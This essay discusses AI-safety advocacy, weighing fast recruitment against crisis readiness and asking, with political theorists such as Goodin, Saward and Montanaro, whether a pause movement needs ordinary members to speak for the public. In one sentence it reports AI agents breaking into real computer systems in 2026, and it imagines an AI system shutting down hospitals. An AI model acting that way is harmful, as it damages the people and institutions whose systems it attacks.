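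Katja Grace designed Firebell for a short timeline. Its members would recruit others, perhaps with a daily challenge and a leaderboard of top recruiters. Such a group could grow much faster than one that coaches each new leader. But a leaderboard rewards people for signing up their friends, not for keeping them involved, and a large group that forms in a month can shrink just as quickly.

If advocates have only a year, they will probably gain more by working with organizations that already have members than by starting new ones. A union local whose officers agree with them can contact a thousand people within a week, whereas a new group might take all year to find fifty. The members would still need persuading, and a rushed campaign would leave little time to listen to them. Existing members, such as the teachers who agree with Randi Weingarten's call for a pause, are best placed to act quickly.

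### Being ready before a crisis

PauseAI responds to the lack of time by arguing that a shock could bring in more people in a week than years of leafleting. Mark and Paul Engler, in *This Is an Uprising* (2016), call such a surge of participation a "moment of the whirlwind." PauseAI adds that a movement can use such a moment only if it already has trained people and a clear demand.

If an AI system shut down hospitals in several states, a frightened nurse in a town without a group might search online, find a petition and sign it. If the town had a group, 40 members could each phone five friends that evening and invite them to a meeting at the library two days later. The group would have speakers who had answered hard questions before, and its members would know whom to call in the congresswoman's office. If 60 strangers came, there would be enough experienced people to talk with each of them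 about what to do next.

Some small-scale evidence supports this. Max Blair could use the Hugging Face incident to get a longer meeting because he already knew the congressional staff. PauseAI has used its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Many volunteers said the message helped them explain the news to people they knew, but that doesn't show that anyone new joined.

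The events of 2026 suggest that organizers who wait for a disaster to draw people in may be disappointed. AI agents broke into real computer systems that summer, and Hashim and Irwin describe a public backlash against the companies. Yet the October walkout brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office. The incidents may have been too abstract, or the groups too small to make use of them.

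Volunteers who joined to prevent a catastrophe will not spend two years updating a phone list while they wait, so the group needs useful work in the meantime, such as helping a school board write rules for chatbots. The group can also use the release of a new AI model to practice for a crisis. The leader asks every member to contact five people within a day, then counts how many people members reached and how many of those wrote to a legislator that week.

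## Whether a movement needs ordinary members to be legitimate

A group that can get several hundred people to write to a congressman in one week may be tempted to tell him that the public wants a pause. It may be right, but most people have never heard of the group and didn't ask it to speak for them. Some advocates think organizing in unions and churches would solve this problem. They hope it will help them win, and they also think a movement has no right to speak for ordinary people unless it includes them.

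Their argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may affect everyone, and might kill everyone.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
3. A movement that claims to speak for those people must therefore include them and answer to them.
4. Most of them won't come looking for the movement, so it has to go where they already meet.

The forum proposal to organize in unions and churches relies on an argument like this but doesn't spell out the steps. The weakest step is from the claim that people have a right to a say over AI to the claim that a campaign group has a duty to include them.

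### Three claims that advocates run together

The claim that the public should control AI is about governments and companies. Whether a movement needs ordinary members to be entitled to speak for the public is a separate question, about the movement's normative legitimacy. Many advocates also believe that officials will listen only to a movement with ordinary members. That belief concerns perceived legitimacy, or whether officials and the public accept the movement as a rightful voice.

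Someone can hold any of these views without the others. A professor with no followers can call for a referendum on superintelligence. A lobbyist who thinks voters have poor judgment may still recruit thousands of them to write letters, because congressional offices count letters.

The forum proposal mostly argues for public control. Its author expects technocrats to object that people are too stupid or too lazy to govern AI, and replies that the public seems warier of AI than the experts are. That reply would fail if the public came to love AI. The author's better reason is that democracy checks powerful people, whose good character nobody can count on. But AI safety advocates would need a check too, because if they helped write a treaty on frontier AI, they would have power over billions of people who never chose them.

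### Who is affected

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections.

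In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin came close to agreeing with Dahl's friend. He pointed out that the principle can be circular. Suppose a town is deciding whether to dam a river. The farmers downstream would lose their water if the town built the dam, so they should have had a vote, but the decision would hardly affect them if it didn't. The town would have to know the result before it could decide who votes. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect, which in practice means giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

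Giving everyone in the world a say sounds absurd for most policies, but much less so for frontier AI, because human extinction would kill people wherever they lived. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises the difficulty that if people's interests give them a right to take part, those with more at stake might deserve a bigger say. The extinction case avoids this difficulty because everyone alive would lose their life, so an equal say seems fair.

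A pause would affect people much less equally. An electrician might lose two years of work, and a patient might miss a treatment that faster AI progress would have produced in time. Advocates who invoke the principle have to accept that these people get a say too, even if they oppose the pause.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) asked why neighbors should vote together. Living nearby used to be a good sign that people would deal with each other often, on many matters and with important effects. Now people can affect each other just as much from far away, so he would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher level of government in which outsiders could vote on the matters that affect them. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so by Goodin's standard even a perfectly democratic American decision about frontier AI would leave out most of the people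 it might kill.

Some theorists would give a say on a law only to people who must obey it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with that rule and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. The rule may be too narrow for frontier AI, because a woman in Kenya may never have to obey an American law on AI, but an American company's system could still kill her.

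However, a vote may not be what an advocate needs most. According to Fung and Gray, Joseph Carens thinks the main questions about immigration are about what states may do to people, and who takes part in the decision is secondary. Much the same could be true of AI. If 51 percent of people voted to accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction in return for cheap energy and new medicines, the other 49 percent would still have good reason to say that nobody had the right to gamble with their lives, and an advocate can make that argument without any members.

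Goodin's principle also applies to governments. It helps decide who should vote on a law, but not who should belong to a group that campaigns for one. Most of the other theorists Fung and Gray discuss extend it to companies, charities and civic groups, but they need further reasons to do so.

### Speaking for people who didn't ask

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representation happens not only through elections but also whenever someone claims to stand for others and an audience responds. Suppose a speaker at a PauseAI rally says that the British people want to slow AI down. She is presenting PauseAI as the voice of a worried nation, both to the crowd and to ministers who may hear about it. That worried nation is her portrayal of nearly 70 million people, not all of whom share the worry. Saward notes that people portrayed in this way can always answer back: "who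 are you to tell me what I want?"

In a later paper, *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, Saward (2016) judges such claims by whether the appropriate constituency accepts them under certain conditions. He thinks unelected people can sometimes do things that politicians can't, such as taking up a single neglected grievance, reacting quickly to events and speaking across borders. A congresswoman who has to represent her constituents on dozens of issues may have little time to raise their fear of superintelligence, and even less to raise the fears of people in Kenya.

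Members haven't accepted a claim to speak for them just because they haven't objected to it. If the founder of the Pittsburgh coalition told a congressional office that he spoke for the 2,000 members of its two unions, most members couldn't object because they wouldn't know he had said it. Saward warns that speaking for people in this way can silence them. The founder can avoid the problem by saying only that the two unions have joined the coalition.

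Unelected campaigners have long faced this complaint. After protesters disrupted trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked in 2000 who had elected Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes the question seriously but doesn't treat the lack of an election as decisive. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke for Black Americans far beyond his own congregation, though they hadn't elected him. Montanaro calls people like him self-appointed representatives and argues that they can help democracy, especially when elected politicians neglect a group. If she is right, a movement can represent people who never joined it.

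Montanaro looks for other ways people can authorize such representatives and hold them to account, and some of her examples do badly. The singer Bono met leaders of the richest countries on behalf of Africans, and the World Bank consulted Oxfam as a representative of the world's poor. In both cases, officials decided whom to hear. Regular meetings in Congress give an AI safety group the same kind of perceived legitimacy, but they aren't evidence that anyone outside Congress chose the group. Montanaro also worries that groups with no duty to the people they claim to represent will answer mainly to donors. That risk is real in AI safety, where a few donors provide much of the money.

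Even a generous campaign can harm the people it speaks for. Fung and Gray summarize an argument by Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich about the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana. After the foundation put in about $100 million, deaths from AIDS fell sharply, but infant and maternal deaths rose. Critics think the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. People in Botswana had little chance to influence the program. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should have given them a say even if the program had done no harm, because it is disrespectful to decide what is good for other adults without asking them.

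Unlike the foundation, AI safety advocates would themselves die in the catastrophe they are trying to prevent. But they could still draft a pause that, for example, cut off software a rural clinic relied on. A nurse from that clinic would be much more likely than a policy expert to notice the problem.

A group without members can still be legitimate. Anna Stilz, another of the theorists Fung and Gray discuss, points out that churches, universities and companies can govern themselves legitimately without being directly democratic. A research institute with six employees and no members can do the same, as long as it says it speaks only for those six people.

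### What members have added in the past

In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol described how American civic life changed in the second half of the twentieth century. The large older associations had local chapters that met regularly, collected dues and elected officers, who could rise to state and national posts. From the 1960s, professionals increasingly set up advocacy groups in Washington, with paid staff and money from foundations or from donors reached by mail. Members of these groups often did nothing except send a check. Skocpol thought that ordinary people lost influence as a result, and that the educated people who ran the new groups lost touch with everyone else.

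AI safety began on the professional side of that change. In 2024, Frazier described its community as having no "card-carrying members," only people with similar fears. It had no agreed leaders and no list of eligible voters, so nobody could vote leaders out.

Skocpol's best example of what members can do is the American Legion, a veterans' association with posts in towns across the country. It drafted and lobbied for the GI Bill of 1944, through which millions of veterans went to college or got job training. But many Legion posts were segregated, and officials in the South often kept Black veterans from using the law's benefits. A large membership made the Legion answer to the veterans who ran it, but did much less for the veterans they shut out.

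In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related complaint about their own field, the study of threats to humanity's survival. They argued that its most influential approach relied on moral views that few people share. One is that it would be a catastrophe in the same class as extinction if humanity survived but never reached a technologically advanced future. Someone who believes this might accept more danger from AI to reach that future, while someone who doesn't would rather wait. How much risk to take is therefore partly a moral choice, and Cremer and Kemp thought a small, unusual group shouldn't make it for the whole world.

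They were writing about researchers, however, and wanted a more varied field and more democratic ways to judge risks. A government could provide those without a mass movement. Their paper is good support for public control, but weaker support for the idea that a campaign group must have ordinary members.

### Whether officials listen only to movements with members

People sometimes cite Charles Tilly's account of how movements impress the powerful as a reason to have members. Tilly describes four qualities that movements display. Clergy and mothers with children at the front of a march suggest worthiness, matching badges or songs suggest unity, full streets and long petitions show numbers, and turning out in the rain shows commitment. A group could display all four through people who have no say in its demands. Tilly's account helps explain why officials take notice of a group, but not whether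 the group is entitled to speak for anyone.

In 2009 and 2010, large environmental groups negotiated with companies and legislators over a limit on carbon emissions. The House passed a bill, but it failed in the Senate. In a 2013 report, Skocpol argued that these groups had built too little support outside Washington, unlike the campaigners for health care reform, which became law in 2010. The comparison suggests that members help when an industry fights back, though the recession and Republican opposition also hurt the climate bill, and the president had put health care first. The early successes of AI safety's inside strategy showed that officials will sometimes listen to a movement without members.

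### The case against requiring members

An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge should tell the town, even if nobody there supports her. Supporters wouldn't make her measurements more accurate, and they might tempt her to exaggerate. The same goes for a researcher who thinks frontier AI could escape human control.

This is a strong objection to the view that AI safety advocates should keep quiet until they have a mass movement, but it applies only to the engineer's warning. Whether to close the bridge for a year also depends on how much the closure would hurt the people who use it, and the engineer has no special authority on that question. A call for a pause likewise combines a warning about the danger with a judgment about what people should give up to avoid it. Whether an advocate needs a mass movement behind her therefore depends on whether she is only warning of a danger or also calling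 for a particular response.

| What an advocate says | What would entitle her to say it |
|---|---|
| "This technology could kill us." | Good evidence |
| "Our members want a pause." | Members who know about the demand and were free to reject it |
| "Most of the public wants a pause." | Sound polls, a referendum or a randomly chosen assembly |
| "We made this deal for the public." | Authority from the public, usually through an election |

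People who join a movement are also unusual. If the paying members of PauseAI's French chapter voted on everything, the results would show what a hundred or so very committed people think, in a country of about 68 million. Recruiting in a union branch helps somewhat, because bus drivers join their union for reasons unrelated to AI. A vote in their branch is better evidence of what ordinary drivers think than a show of hands at a rally against superintelligence, though the drivers who come to branch meetings aren't typical either.

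Members can still be useful without being typical. They can notice that a plan would hurt people like them, refuse to campaign for it, and replace the leaders who proposed it. These powers make a movement accountable to its members, but they entitle it to speak only for those members.

A good poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people shows more about what a country thinks than a poll of 10,000 volunteers. A randomly chosen assembly can also show what people want after they have studied the subject. The Swiss assembly, for example, did not ask for a pause despite widespread worry about uncontrollable AI. An advocate who talked only to her own members might never learn that the public could share her worry but reject the solution she proposes.

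But people who answer a poll can't add their own questions, and an assembly's organizers choose its subject, as the Snohomish County residents who wanted to discuss data centers found. An assembly also disbands when its work is done, and an official who dislikes its report can ignore it. Advocates should therefore rely on polls and assemblies to show what the public thinks, and have their own members keep asking the official about the report.

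Having ordinary members does even less to entitle a movement to speak for people in other countries. PauseAI has no organized presence in Asia, where more than half of humanity lives. A hundred American congregations can't authorize anyone to speak for farmers in India, but they don't need the farmers' permission to ask their own government to stop putting those farmers at risk. A treaty would give other governments a say over the terms, though some of those governments don't answer to their own people.

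Advocates also often mention future generations, who can't join a movement. Saward (2006), in *Representation*, looks at environmental writers who speak for nature and for people not yet born. He argues that these writers have to imagine what future people want, and that those people can't correct them. An AI safety advocate is in the same position when she says that our descendants would want us to pause. She may well be right that they would want to exist, but she can't check the rest of what she says for them through any amount of organizing, so she should present it as her own view.

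### Could members change the demand?

A movement can have many ordinary members who have no influence on it. Humanity AI, the group of foundations offering grants for community projects, tries to exclude such cases by asking for communities that are "setting the agenda, not just informing it." For a movement that wants to speak for its members, the most useful question is whether they could change its demand or only support it. Signs include who writes the options, whether members can vote no, and what happened the last time they disagreed with their leaders.

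A union vote is a fairly good source of legitimacy. If a teacher asks her local to support a pause in AI development, her colleagues can amend or reject the resolution, so passing it is evidence that they support it. They may add a promise to protect school software, or ask for licensing instead. The advocate has to be willing to accept defeat, because if she would ignore a vote against her, the vote is only a way of collecting support.

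Members have less influence at the higher levels of an organization. The American Federation of Teachers kept its AI academy despite votes in California against taking AI companies' money. Its president's call for a pause doesn't pass the test yet, because she made it in her own name. If delegates who were free to change or reject the call adopted it in 2028, she could call it the union's position. She would still be speaking only for the union's members, not for the American public.

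A parish listening period can give people even more control, because no demand exists until they have talked. If the parishioners choose to work on rents and the AI safety advocate on the team accepts that, they have set the agenda. But if she arrives with a petition for a pause and uses the conversations to find signers, they can only support a demand she has already chosen. The priest, whom the parishioners didn't elect, may also be able to stop the campaign. Stilz would probably not object to a church governing itself this way, but the team should speak only for the people who took part, not for every Catholic in town.

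In a centrally controlled chapter, members may choose the speakers, date and route of a march, but not its purpose. PauseAI's chapters have more freedom, but they can't contradict its public positions, and the central organization can take away their right to use its name. Chapter leaders and senior volunteers can give advice through a council. PauseAI says it would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but ordinary members have no clear way to make it do so.

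PauseAI therefore fails the test, but this isn't a serious fault, because people know from its name what it wants before they join, and they can leave if they stop wanting it. It can truthfully say that thousands of people support its call for a pause. But those people were selected for agreeing with it, so their number doesn't show what a union branch or a parish would decide if it were free to choose.

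The same rules that stop newcomers from turning the group to another cause also stop them from correcting a mistake. A group could partly protect itself from both dangers by letting members change its demand only by a large majority. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and 400 people join after a fight over a data center, all wanting it to campaign about water instead of a pause. If all 1,400 vote, the newcomers need support from 301 original members under a simple majority rule, but 534, more than half, under a two-thirds rule.

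Under the two-thirds rule, newcomers can't take over the group alone, but they can change its demand if they persuade most of the existing members. A determined minority could also use the rule to keep a bad demand in place for years. The group might therefore vote on the demand every two years and publish the result, so that a congressman who hears that its members want a pause can see how many of them voted for one.
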